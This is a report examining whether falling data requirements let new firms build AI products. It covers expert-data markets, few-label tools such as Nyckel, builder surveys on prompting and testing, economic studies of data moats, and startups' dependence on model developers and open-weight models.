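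The buyers are largely model developers, who want different work from what product builders used to buy. Labelling companies used to pay many people to say whether a picture contained a pedestrian. Current models can do that, so a label from someone who knows no more than the model is worth very little. Improving a model's legal reasoning requires people who can spot mistakes in it. The web has many finished contracts and diagnoses but few records of experts explaining why a plausible draft was wrong.

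The range of prices fits this account. Mercor's average rate is about 60 times the 10 yuan an hour that the sewing workers get for wearing a camera. The two payments are not quite comparable, because the workers also earn a wage for the sewing, but the gap suggests that model developers pay for scarce skills and get recordings of common ones cheaply. Recordings of common skills also sell for more than the people who make them are paid. Yi reports that one Chinese collector pays its recruits 20 to 45 yuan for each usable hour of video, minus 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment, while comparable data sell for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. At those prices, JD's 10 million hours would be worth 1 to 3 billion yuan, or about $140 million to $420 million.

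The market for data on physical work is also attracting language-model companies. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, November 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a startup that pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical jobs, counts three frontier AI laboratories among its customers.

Spending on human data has therefore moved from people who build products to people who build models. The evidence that product builders spend less is weaker than the evidence that model builders spend more, because revenue figures for a few large firms don't show how much ordinary companies used to spend on labels or what they spend now. Employees did much of that labelling, so it never appeared as revenue. The benefit to product builders is fairly clear, though. When a laboratory pays a lawyer $85 an hour to correct a model, everyone who rents the model benefits, including people who could never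 have afforded the lawyer.

### Money, permission or time

Data on robot movements and expert judgement are hard to obtain mainly because they are expensive. Large companies are buying both. These shortages are the most likely to ease for small builders, who can use the resulting models without paying for the data themselves if the companies sell access at a reasonable price. Cost is also the main obstacle to recording less-used languages, although finding speakers takes time and communities may have good reasons to refuse.

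The main obstacle to obtaining confidential records is permission. The records exist, but money alone does not give a buyer the right to them. Needing fewer examples helps a hospital that wants to build its own software, but an outsider still has to persuade the hospital to share any records.

Data on rare events are hard to obtain mainly because a company has to wait for the events to happen, although a bigger fleet shortens the wait. Labeled tabular data are also hard to obtain when the label is a future outcome, such as whether a borrower repays a ten-year loan. A company that has kept good records for a decade already has those labels, and a new competitor cannot get them any faster by using a better model.

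## What people who build AI products report

Experiments measure how many labels a method needs to reach a given score, but not whether someone building a product can get those labels or what else takes up their time. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from builders' own accounts in interviews, essays and surveys. These accounts include things that benchmarks don't measure, but many of the builders are also selling something, which may bias what they report.

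### Nyckel and its customers

Nyckel grew out of a website called What's That Charge, a crowdsourced dictionary of credit-card charges. The site's developer, a software engineer named Dan, wanted to check automatically whether a piece of text was a charge. The classifiers he could rent detected spam or offensive language, and the alternative was to assemble a training system on Amazon's cloud. Oscar Beijbom, an AI researcher, was tired of assembling such a system for every new project. The two founded Nyckel to build that system once for everybody, Beijbom told Kaul in early 2023.

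A Nyckel customer uploads examples with the answers the system should give. Nyckel trains several pretrained networks on them at once, which takes five to ten seconds. The customer's software can then send Nyckel new inputs. Customers never choose a model or learn which one they are using. To check the result, Nyckel uses cross-validation, which uses the same labeled examples for both training and testing. It might split 100 examples into five groups of 20, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until it has tested on every group. Customers then see the predictions for their own examples instead of statistics such as precision and recall, which Beijbom thinks most people don't really understand.

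In this setting, he estimates that 100 labels and 20 minutes now do what once took 10,000 labels. The saving goes beyond labelling. A company that trained its own models used to need hired labellers, software to choose which examples they should label, software to track experiments, and systems to store, run and monitor the finished models. Beijbom forecast slower growth for the makers of these tools as well as for labelling companies.

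Foregon, a Brazilian financial company, had a problem with people signing up with someone else's photograph. Its technical lead opened a Nyckel account, uploaded examples of real and fake profile pictures, and had a working detector in a day or two without asking Nyckel for help. Taimi, a dating service for LGBTQ people, wanted to catch scams and overly explicit comments. It trained a filter on its own examples because ready-made filters didn't suit a dating service, which has different standards from most websites for what is acceptable.

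These cases are believable, but Beijbom chose them, and he was describing a product he sells. Anyone who uploaded 100 photographs, got a useless detector and gave up would be unlikely to appear in such an interview. Foregon did without a machine-learning engineer, but it had a technical lead who could connect the detector to its sign-up page. Beijbom says the typical buyer is a chief technology officer or senior product manager at a small or medium-sized startup.

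### How long the labelling takes

Labelling 100 examples in 20 minutes allows 12 seconds for each, which is reasonable for a profile picture but too fast for many other tasks. The table also shows one minute per label, about what SQuAD's reading questions took, and three minutes, the time assumed earlier for a radiologist's scan.

| Time per label | 100 labels | 10,000 labels | 1 million labels |
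|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 3,300 hours |
| 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 167 hours | 16,700 hours |
| 3 minutes | 5 hours | 500 hours | 50,000 hours |

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so one person would need more than a year and a half to make a million quick labels, but less than a working week to make 10,000. Beijbom also told Kaul that 100 labels take an hour, and at that speed 10,000 would take two and a half weeks. A determined person could always have labeled 10,000 examples, so the fall from 10,000 labels to 100 did not make easy tasks possible for the first time.

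Smaller data requirements changed who was willing to label data. A product manager can fit 20 minutes of labelling between meetings, but few would spend a week on it before knowing whether the idea works. When labelling took that long, companies left it to hired labellers and machine-learning engineers, who Beijbom thinks were the wrong people for the job. A content moderator knows which comments a site's users will tolerate, but the machine-learning engineer who used to train the filter might not.

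Falling data requirements make a bigger difference when each label requires an expert. A doctor could label 100 scans in an afternoon, but 10,000 would take three months of full-time work, which hardly any practising doctor could spare. So needing fewer labels probably helps most where the expert has another job.

Ng's smartphone factory could not have bought a million photographs of scratched phones, because they don't exist. In an interview reported in *Don't buy the 'big data' hype, says cofounder of Google Brain* (Gordon, 2021), he adds that two inspectors in the same factory may record the same defects completely differently. A model trained on 10,000 photographs can learn roughly the average of their opinions, but with only 100, a few odd decisions can noticeably shift what it treats as a scratch. The factory therefore has to agree on what counts as a scratch before anyone labels the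 photographs, and the head of quality control is better placed to decide that than a machine-learning engineer.

### Building the product before collecting the data

Teams traditionally collected labels, trained a model and then built a product around it. In Latent Space's *The Rise of the AI Engineer* (2023), Shawn Wang, a software engineer who writes as swyx, described the opposite order, which he calls "Fire, ready, aim". A product manager or software engineer writes a prompt for an existing language model, builds a rough product on it and finds out whether anyone wants it. The team collects its own data to fine-tune a model only after that.

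Startups were already working this way before ChatGPT. Vu Ha advised new companies at the AI2 Incubator in Seattle, mostly teams with three or fewer technical people. *ML In Startups* (Ha, 2021) recommends using pretrained models to get a first version of common language features running within a week. The team can improve it with some light labelling in the second week. After that, the most important examples come from real use of the product.

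The main advantage of the new order is that a team doesn't pay for labels until it has some evidence that they will be useful. Startups often discover that customers want something slightly different from what they first asked for. If a company has labelled 10,000 messages as complaints or not, and its customers then decide they would rather sort messages by urgency, most of that work is wasted. Ha describes such labels as a kind of debt. In joshnroy's *Cold Start in the Age of LLMs*, an engineer says that moving an email system to client-facing messages would once have required a new dataset and a retrained model, but now takes changes to a few lines of a prompt.

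Ha also tried a classifier with no labels, asking a pretrained model to find requests for a meeting in about 364,000 sentences from the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. It gave 262 of them a confidence score of at least 99%. Ha checked 12 of these at random, and all were requests to meet, in wording as varied as "Let's get together" and an invitation to dinner. That is impressive for a few lines of code, but it measures only precision. The 262 sentences are about one in 1,400, and office workers surely propose meetings more often than that, so the classifier probably missed most of the requests at this threshold, though Ha would have needed labels to find out how many.

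The new order works less well when the first version is too poor for anyone to use. Ha warns that a startup may get 80% of the way with public data and need its own users' data for the rest, but it won't have users until the product is good enough. He suggests having people check the cases where the model has low confidence, or offering something easier, such as search instead of automatic recommendations.

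Wang put the saving much higher than Ha did, guessing that teams could test ideas for AI products 1,000 to 10,000 times more cheaply than before. But to get that figure he combined a guessed increase in speed with a guess about how many more software people there are than machine-learning specialists, and having more people available doesn't make each test cheaper. His guess for speed alone, 10 to 100 times, is more plausible for a first prototype. Wang also had a stake in the idea, since the essay announced a conference for the new profession it described.

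### Testing before launch or after it

Ng and Beijbom agree that training now takes few labels, but they draw different conclusions about testing. In his letter *Beyond Test Sets*, Ng suggests that teams might skip the test set and explains why. When a project needed 10,000 labels for training, another 1,000 for testing were a small addition. Once a prompt can produce a working classifier in minutes, collecting those 1,000 becomes the slowest part of the project.

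Ng describes teams that first launch a system in "shadow mode", in which it processes real inputs and the team monitors its outputs without acting on them. If the results look acceptable, the teams let the system make real decisions. They collect a test set later, and only if they need to measure small improvements. Ng makes an exception for areas such as healthcare, criminal justice, finance and insurance, where mistakes or bias could do serious harm.

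Beijbom told Kaul that builders should test any model on their own data before putting it into production, with perhaps 10 to 100 examples. He was particularly annoyed by people who wrote a prompt to use GPT-3 as a classifier and hoped it would work. His advice suits a company whose customers upload labelled data, but testing has also become easier, and if labelling 100 examples takes 20 minutes, builders have little reason to launch without doing it.

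The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ng also wants to test on the builder's own data, just later. His approach works best where people already do the job. In the phone factory, the system can run alongside a human inspector and be checked against the inspector's decisions without extra labeling, though those decisions reflect only one person's judgment. If nobody has been sorting the messages, someone still has to label a sample.

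In *Evaluation Part I*, a lesson for programmers, Ng shows a builder adjusting a prompt until it works on one to five examples, then adding any tricky ones that turn up in use. His shop assistant, which looks up products, ends up with ten examples and gets nine right. Ng admits that ten examples prove almost nothing statistically. They are still useful for checking that a new prompt hasn't broken something that used to work. The score doesn't measure how often the assistant would fail in ordinary use, because the builder chose many of the examples for being difficult.

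Testing can take a lot of work in the areas Ng treats as exceptions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps clinicians get approval from insurers before treating a patient. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. The team seems to have used existing models without fine-tuning them, so it needed few or no labels to build the system. But it spent months collecting and labelling data to test it, because no public data existed and the labels required experts. Real outcomes, such as financial losses or delayed approvals, arrived too late to help much. In use, a second model scores the system's confidence in each answer, and experts check the doubtful answers and a random sample of the rest.

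### What surveys find about prompting, fine-tuning and testing

Pan and colleagues studied AI agents, systems in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial. Of the 20 teams, 14 used only existing models, without changing the weights. Five fine-tuned models on labelled examples, though four of them also used unmodified models. Another team used models trained by trial and error for scientific discovery.

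Only two of the 14 teams said outright that existing models already met their needs. Others avoided fine-tuning because it takes a lot of work that they would have to repeat whenever a new version of the underlying model came out. The learning curves suggest that some of these teams might have gained accuracy from a few hundred labels, but they might still have decided that the gain wasn't worth the maintenance. A need for speed can lead teams to fine-tune. Of four teams whose products had to respond within a fixed time, three adapted the model's weights.

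Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring, or giving different users different versions and comparing the results. In the survey, 74% said people checked the system's outputs and 52% used a language model as a judge. Those percentages come from only 31 answers, so the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points even if the 31 were a random sample.

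Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and their survey respondents largely through events connected with the University of California, Berkeley. They studied only systems that had reached real users. If teams that never tested their product were more likely to fail, this method would leave many of them out and make careless testing look safer than it is. The researchers say their results describe how teams work and are not reliable estimates of how common each practice is.

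A larger survey from 2026 has a similar problem with its sample. The investment firm Amplify Partners ran it with two software companies, Notion and Vercel, between 16 May and 15 June. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports 1,048 respondents, while Notion reports 1,053. The largest groups were founders or chief technology officers (23%) and people who call themselves AI engineers (19%). About 68% of respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people.

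When the survey asked builders how they adapted a model's behaviour, 80% said prompting, 49% said retrieval (looking up relevant documents and adding them to the input) and 26% said fine-tuning. In answer to other questions, 17% said they used an open-weight model that their own team had fine-tuned, and about half said they had built, bought or were still working on some kind of fine-tuning system. Depending on the question, between about a sixth and a half of these builders do work that might need training labels. Only 9% used models that their company had trained from scratch, so nearly all builders start from somebody else's model.

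Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) finds that most respondents are still just updating their prompts. The share who fine-tune was about a third lower than the 41% in the previous year's survey, and the share who use retrieval fell from 70% to 49%. Better models are unlikely to have caused such large drops in both techniques within a year. A change in who answered, or in how the survey worded the question, seems a likelier explanation.

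To test their AI systems, 61% of respondents reviewed outputs by hand or did "vibe checks", which means reading some outputs and judging whether they seem right. Another common method was using a language model as a judge (41%), while 27% had a test set and 11% had no formal process. Respondents could choose several answers. When Yaron asked about the biggest challenge in their AI systems, 20% named evaluation, the most common answer, and 18% named coordinating agents.

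Surveys of different samples can produce very different results. Only 9% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey used software to improve their prompts automatically. In *AI Builders Survey 2025*, Tunguz (2025) found that 88% of builders used automated methods to improve what they give their models. Tunguz, an investor, used a broader definition, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. He also found that 65% used artificial data to create tests, while 24% used it for fine-tuning. If this pattern holds more widely, builders feel the shortage of examples more in testing than in training, and are using model-written examples to make up for it.

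### The work besides the model

A product that needs no labels can still take a lot of work to build. For *The Product Beyond the Model* (2023), Nahar, Zhang and colleagues searched more than 400,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for finished products that contained machine learning and that ordinary people could use. They found 262 and spent 10 to 15 hours on each of 30, including a plant identifier, a scanner app and a video-conferencing system.

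On average, the 30 products had 23,000 lines of code for machine learning and 971,000 lines for everything else, such as the interface, accounts and storage. Machine learning therefore made up about 2% of the code. These averages overstate how much other code a typical small product needs, because the researchers deliberately included some of the largest projects, and in 13 of the 30 the model was an optional extra, like recognising facial expressions in a video call. Products built around a model were much smaller, averaging 112,000 lines and between one and two main contributors, but that is still a lot of programming for someone who has only a good idea and 100 labelled examples.

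The people who did this work were mostly ordinary programmers. Of the 92 core contributors whose background Nahar and colleagues could identify, 74 were software engineers and 10 were machine-learning specialists. Thirteen of the products relied entirely on models made by others. In the 2026 survey of people who build on language models, Yaron found that 46% had more than ten years of experience in software, and that half of that group had worked with AI for three years or less. Ready-made models seem to have let a large number of experienced programmers into AI work, but it is less clear from either source that they let in people who couldn't program.

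The older products also qualify Wang's claim about the reversed order. Sixteen of the 30 started without a model and added one later, while seven started with the model. But whenever the model was the main point of the product, the developers built it first. Most of these projects predate the language models Wang had in mind, which give a builder the working core of a product on the first day.

Model testing was about as rare as in the later surveys. Of the 30 products, 23 had tests for their ordinary code, but only eight had any for the model, and only one monitored how its model performed in use. Those eight make up 27%, the same share that reported having a test set in 2026, and close to the five in 20 teams with a benchmark in Pan and colleagues' interviews. The close match is partly luck, since two of the samples are tiny and the three studies define testing differently. Still, volunteers,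 startups and large companies all seem to skip model tests more often than not, and they did so before prompting made that tempting.

Coding agents can now write much of the remaining code. In RedMonk's *How Shawn (swyx) Wang Defines the AI Engineer* (2025), Wang said that building software by describing it lets many more people produce software. He also complained that it encourages them to stop when the software is 80% done, though the last 20% is most of the work. Willison (2025) quotes Ng as saying that by June 2025 businesses were seeking developers who could combine AI components into applications and program quickly with AI assistance, ideally with a good sense of product design. Ng's description does not mention collecting labels or training models.

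In the 2026 survey, 38% of respondents said non-developers were shipping features to their company's customers, though only 17% said this happened regularly and for all parts of the product. Another 32% said non-developers built prototypes or other useful things without shipping them. These non-developers generally work alongside engineers who can review what they make, so the survey can't show how far they would get on their own. The extra reviewing was named as the worst effect of AI-assisted development by 28% of respondents.

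## Studies of whether data keeps new firms out

The people who answered these surveys had already started building, so the surveys can't measure how many others a lack of data has kept out. Economists have mostly studied that question indirectly, by measuring how much data helps existing firms.

### A threshold model

Suppose that a product needs at least *n* usable examples, and that the share of organisations holding that many falls as a power of *n*:

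$$S(n) = c\,n^{-a}$$

Here *c* is a constant, and *a* describes how quickly large collections become rare. When the requirement drops from 1,000,000 examples to 10,000, the number of organisations that qualify grows by a factor of

$$\frac{S(10{,}000)}{S(1{,}000{,}000)} = 100^{a}$$

which is 10 if *a* is 0.5 and 100 if *a* is 1. These values are only illustrations. The real exponent is unmeasured, and it presumably differs between customer emails, which nearly every company has, and photographs of scratched phones.

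A builder also needs skill, money and customers. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 organisations, 1,000 hold a million examples and 3,000 have everything else the product requires. With *a* at 0.5, reducing the requirement from a million examples to 10,000 raises the number with enough data from 1,000 to 10,000. The number that can build the product grows by less if large companies tend to have both the data and everything else. If the original 1,000 were all among the 3,000, the number of possible builders could at most triple. If having data is unrelated to having the rest, the number grows tenfold, from 30 to 300. In both cases it can't pass 3,000, however little data the product needs. Coding agents may be raising that limit by reducing the skill required, though the amount of code written has grown much faster than the amount of software released.

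The model covers only whether a newcomer can build a working product. An established company with more data may still have a better one. In *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*, Ng defines a data moat as access to data that makes it difficult for competitors to enter a company's business. Such a moat can still exist when everyone has enough data to start.

### What more data is worth to a firm

For *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth* (2021), Bessen, Impink and colleagues contacted 2,517 AI startups, most of them listed in the company database Crunchbase, and received 325 responses over 15 months. Of the startups that described their data, 56% used some of their own that they could keep from others, 79% used data from their customers, and 41% used both. About 38% therefore relied on customers' data without having any of their own, and about 6% had neither. A lack of private data had evidently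 not stopped these companies from starting. Most of them had also attracted some investment, since the Crunchbase list included only funded companies.

Bessen and colleagues then asked whether startups with their own data went on to raise more venture capital. They matched these startups with others of similar age, size and location, which left a sample of 150, and compared the funding they raised between January 2019 and May 2020. Startups with their own data raised more, by 2.66 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 1.02.

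The difference of 2.66 combines the chance of raising any money with the amount raised, because many of the startups raised nothing in that period and appear in the data as zeros. The average score was 4.3, whereas a $3 million investment would score about 15. If that was a typical amount, about three in ten startups raised money, and those with private data were about 18 percentage points more likely to do so. This reconstruction is rough, but it is more plausible than taking 2.66 literally, which would mean about 14 times as much money.

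The difference in funding associated with private data came from markets where founders said that owning data was a major advantage. It was 4.5 among 61 startups in those markets, but slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero among 59 others.

Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that causation may run the other way, since a well-funded startup can get data more easily. A bigger limitation for the question of entry is that their survey, like the surveys of builders, missed anyone whom a lack of data had kept out. Funding also reflects what investors believe about data, and in 2019 many believed that having it protected a company from competitors.

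The researchers think that private data attracts investment because rivals can't copy a product without it. If they are right, smaller data requirements may not bring in as many firms as some people hope. When fifty examples are enough to build a product, a startup can enter the market, but so can anyone who wants to copy it. Bessen and colleagues similarly suspect that public datasets may not bring in many startups, because investors hesitate to fund something that anyone could build.

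*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) measured the value of additional data more directly, using Amazon's forecasts of each product's sales. Amazon gets more data by selling a product for longer or by selling more products of the same kind. A longer sales history improved a product's forecast, though each additional period helped less than the one before. Having more products in a category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. On this evidence, a shop that sells a few hundred products doesn't need Amazon's range to forecast well, but it does need to have sold those products for a while.

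Amazon's forecasts also improved over the years even after the researchers controlled for both kinds of data. They attribute this to better models and technology. A newcomer can hire people who know better methods, or rent the methods, but it can't buy three years of its own sales data. Bajari worked for Amazon, and the finding that a huge range of products brings little advantage is convenient for a company that regulators accuse of being too powerful. Forecasting is a small part of what makes Amazon hard to compete with, so the study is better evidence about the value of data than about entry into retail.

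*A.I. Adoption in America* (2024), which uses survey data from before generative AI, found that younger American firms were more likely to use AI than older firms of the same size and industry. Young firms have had less time to collect data, so this suggests that a long history of data was not essential for using AI. But using AI is easier than building a product around it, and young firms also have fewer old systems to replace.

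All three studies cover the years before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether generative AI has led people to found more companies. They suggest that even then, additional data was much more useful to some businesses than to others. *Understanding How Startups Use AI* (2025) points out that adapting a language model to a particular use still requires training data and a database from which the model can look things up. Teams often wait until just before the product goes into use to connect their company's live data, and then have to do so with little preparation.

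### Whether a lead in data lasts

Casado and Lauten (2019), in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, argue that data has rarely protected companies well. They work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and were writing for founders who expected their growing collections of data to keep competitors away.

The main example is a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The first transcripts a company collects cover common questions such as "Where is my package?", but most questions are messier, and customers ask many of them only once. At Eloquent Labs, which made such chatbots, about 20% of the data-collection effort covered about 20% of what customers wanted. Coverage then levelled off at around 40%, and more transcripts brought no further advantage. Useful new examples became more expensive to find and helped fewer customers, while old ones went out of date. A competitor could therefore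 catch up without collecting as much data as the leader.

Casado and Lauten think that a startup needs only enough data to begin, which it can collect from the web, early users or related tasks, or generate itself. They mention a startup where a handful of engineers trained a system on artificial data and beat two giant companies. The giants had decades of records from around the world, but lost because those records didn't suit the problem.

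Casado and Lauten offer only one graph and one anonymous success story, which is weak evidence, and as venture capitalists they make money when startups beat established companies. Their chatbot example is also out of date. A current language model can handle a question nobody has asked before, so a company no longer needs an example of each question, and the 40% limit no longer applies. This change still supports their conclusion, because it makes the leader's years of transcripts less valuable.

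They concede that some companies have lasting protection. Credit bureaus such as Equifax and Experian have dominated their markets for decades with records that others can't get. Needing less training data probably won't change this, because a lender wants to know whether a particular person has repaid previous loans, and a model can't infer that from other people's records, however well it was pretrained.

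The economist Joshua Gans, in *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, separates the market for training data, from which a model learns, from the market for input data, which it needs each time it makes a prediction. As Korinek and Vipra (2024) summarise his work in *Concentrating Intelligence*, training data mainly affects who can enter a market, while input data more directly affects the cost and quality of products already in it. Pretraining has reduced the need for training data but not for input data. A startup can now build a good detector of unhappy customers with very few labels, but it still needs a company's permission to read its customers' messages. The company itself usually has the relevant data already, as Korinek and Vipra observe.

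Casado and Lauten also allow that a cancer test with 85% accuracy would attract more use than one with 80%, and that the extra use would bring in data to improve it further. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright call this cycle data-enabled learning. People often cite it as the reason newcomers can't catch up, but in *Is knowledge power?* Hagiu and Wright argue that it creates a strong advantage only under fairly demanding conditions. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, an article for executives, they go further and write that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers".

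For data to keep new firms out, the value of learning from it has to be large compared with the rest of the product, and has to keep growing as more people use the product. A smart thermostat meets neither condition very well. It quickly learns when its owner likes the house warm, so Nest, which made the first one, soon had serious competitors. What it learns about one household is of little use to another. Existing customers have a reason to stay, because a new thermostat would have to learn their habits again, but their data doesn't help Nest win new customers. TikTok's recommendations are a much stronger case, since they improve with everyone's viewing, are the main reason people use the app, and depend on data that nobody else has.

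Competitors may also be able to copy an improvement without the data behind it, or find a substitute for the data. Vaak, a Japanese startup, acquired 100,000 hours of surveillance video from shops to train software that spots shoplifting, but Hagiu and Wright think many other startups could get similar video. A newcomer can even have an advantage if it has more left to learn than the leader, because each new customer is then worth more to it and it can afford to charge less.

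The case for a lasting data advantage is strongest for products in which rare failures matter. Hagiu and Wright use the example of Mobileye, whose systems warn drivers of collisions. Such a system might reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data, but need far more to reach 99% or 99.99%. In 10,000 dangerous situations, it would fail 1,000 times at 90% accuracy, 100 times at 99% and once at 99.99%. The last improvements take the most data and are worth the most to customers. Better pretraining may help a newcomer reach 99% with less driving data, but by the rule of three, it would still need about 30,000 dangerous situations without a failure to show that it had reached 99.99%. A company with millions of cars on the road encounters that many in normal use. For such products, the leader's data may now be as much of an advantage in testing as in training.

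Speech-recognition programs used to adapt to each user's voice, so they improved the longer someone used them. Once researchers had systems that worked for new speakers, many companies began to sell transcription. Hagiu and Wright predicted in 2021 that pretraining would weaken data advantages in other fields in the same way, and language models have since had much the same effect on sorting and summarising text.

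Governments could try to weaken the leaders' advantage by making them share their data, but Hagiu and Wright warn in *Data-enabled learning* that this may leave customers worse off. Presumably a company that has to share what it learns from its customers has less reason to attract them with low prices.

### Dependence on model developers

A startup that needs only fifty examples usually depends on a model that someone else pretrained on trillions of words. Several economists think the barrier to entry has moved to developing those models.

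Korinek and Vipra base their argument on costs. They cite an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and another that spending on the leading models had been growing 3.09-fold a year. If that rate continued, a leading model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026. Serving an additional customer costs little by comparison, so a company with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. If customers paid model developers $12 billion a year more than it cost to serve them, that surplus would cover about 90 models at $130 million each, but only three at $3.8 billion. Korinek and Vipra note that the market is growing too, and don't claim to know whether costs or revenues will grow faster.

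Data can still be a barrier for model developers. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collection software, while Google and Meta can train on what people post to their own platforms. A new developer would also have to compete for the expensive expert judgement that the leading laboratories now buy.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of other technologies. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep newcomers out for long, because ideas about how to build models spread quickly. But newcomers lack the other things a successful model requires, including computing power, non-public training data, safety procedures and the information that comes from having many users. They expect a few companies to control these assets and newcomers to build applications on those companies'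 models, much as developers of phone apps depend on Apple and Google.

There was already evidence against this prediction when Korinek and Vipra published their paper. In September 2023 they had described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the price of generating text by 92% in under 20 months. Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three 17 months after its founding. It needed enormous amounts of money to do so, so its example shows only that a very rich newcomer could enter.

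Having to stay in the application layer barely restricts most people who want to build a product, since something like a complaint sorter belongs there anyway. The terms of access matter more. In a 2022 essay for a16z, the founder of the startup Hyperia warned that a company renting a model can face outages, usage limits and sudden policy changes, and that its costs rise with every customer. Hyperia had started with rented models and later trained its own, at considerable expense. Its founder thought many startups would have to do the same to make a profit.

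A model developer can also become a competitor. Andrusko and Rampell (2025), in *Fruits of the Walled Garden*, give the example of Sora 2, the video app OpenAI used to enter a market that startups had hoped to serve. They invest in startups too, but the conflict of interest they describe is real. A developer can also favour some customers over others. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could.

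Competition authorities share these concerns. According to Korinek and Vipra, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 that companies controlling essential inputs might restrict access to them, that powerful companies in existing markets might distort competition in AI, and that partnerships between the leading firms might extend their dominance. In July 2024 the British authority joined its American and European counterparts in a statement on the same risks. These warnings concern what could happen and aren't evidence that anyone has kept an application developer out.

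### A withdrawal and an alternative

Application developers lost access to a model in June 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market on 12 June. The administration used export controls, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

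Other developers' models were affected too. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that in October the administration had still not published its rules for new models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models the rules covered.

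The withdrawal supports the view that application developers depend on a few suppliers, but it differs somewhat from what Azoulay and colleagues describe. They expected model developers to restrict access for their own benefit, whereas Anthropic lost sales. Concentration made it easy for the government to intervene, because one order to Anthropic affected everybody who had built on its best models.

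How much this harmed a product depended on how easily its developer could change models. Someone who sorts complaints with a prompt can send the same prompt to another company's model within minutes, and such a simple task rarely needs the best model available. But the new model may make different mistakes, and a developer without a test set wouldn't know what had changed. Products that relied on abilities only the withdrawn models had would have been harder to move.

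Startups can avoid this risk by using open-weight models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. That worries governments, but it also means that nobody else can switch off a copy that a startup runs on its own computers. Azoulay and colleagues, with Meta in mind, thought that the best hope for an open market might be a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals. Chinese companies have since taken on much of that role.

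*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a congressional investigation into three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. In a report produced with the House's committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the spread of these models to their cost, the ease of customising them and performance close to that of the best models. It adds that no American open-weight model offers what the market wants at a comparable price. The committees' Republican chairmen want to discourage the use of Chinese models, so they had little reason to exaggerate the models' quality, but they did have a reason to exaggerate how widely companies use them. The Homeland Security Committee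 says much of this use is hard to track.

Of the three, Anysphere is the most relevant to the question of entry. It began by connecting a code editor to other companies' models, and later reportedly built its own model, Composer 2, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). It thus moved from developing applications to adapting models without paying to pretrain one. That is more freedom than Azoulay and colleagues expected newcomers to have, but Anysphere was already well funded by then, and Airbnb and DoorDash are not newcomers. A letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) acknowledges that startups may choose these models for the same reasons,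 but gives no number.

Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* cites a Mozilla report that found open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the revenue. If so, open models bring in about a twelfth as much revenue as closed ones for the same amount of work. A startup that switches to an open model may not save that much, because Mozilla campaigns for open software and the revenue figure may leave out what companies spend on running the models themselves.

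Open weights replace one kind of dependence with another. The House Homeland Security Committee believes that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models comes from abilities extracted from American ones, and that Chinese companies have begun looking for ways to make money from models they used to give away. If American companies prevent the copying, or Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights, the free models could fall behind. The committee also warns that removing Chinese models from American systems would take years, as removing Huawei's network equipment did. Small rural phone companies had bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked.

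Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Customers can still refuse to buy software that contains one, so a startup that hopes to sell to the government or a bank has to consider that before choosing a model. If no customer objects, the startup can keep using its downloaded copy indefinitely, but it depends on someone else to publish a better model.

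## Counts of builders and of the software they release

A startup that builds on somebody else's model doesn't need anyone who can train one, which means far more people could found it. In 2023, several people tried to estimate how many. *Machine learning needs better tools* (2023), published by Replicate, a company that runs open-source models for its customers, compares about 30 million software engineers with about 500,000 machine-learning engineers, or 60 to one. That June, Shawn Wang's essay for Latent Space compared about 50 million software engineers with about 5,000 researchers of large language models, or 10,000 to one. In a talk later that year, he compared GitHub's 100 million registered developers with roughly 100,000 data scientists and machine-learning engineers, or 1,000 to one, though according to AI Engineer he allowed that the relevant number of developers might be only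 40 to 50 million.

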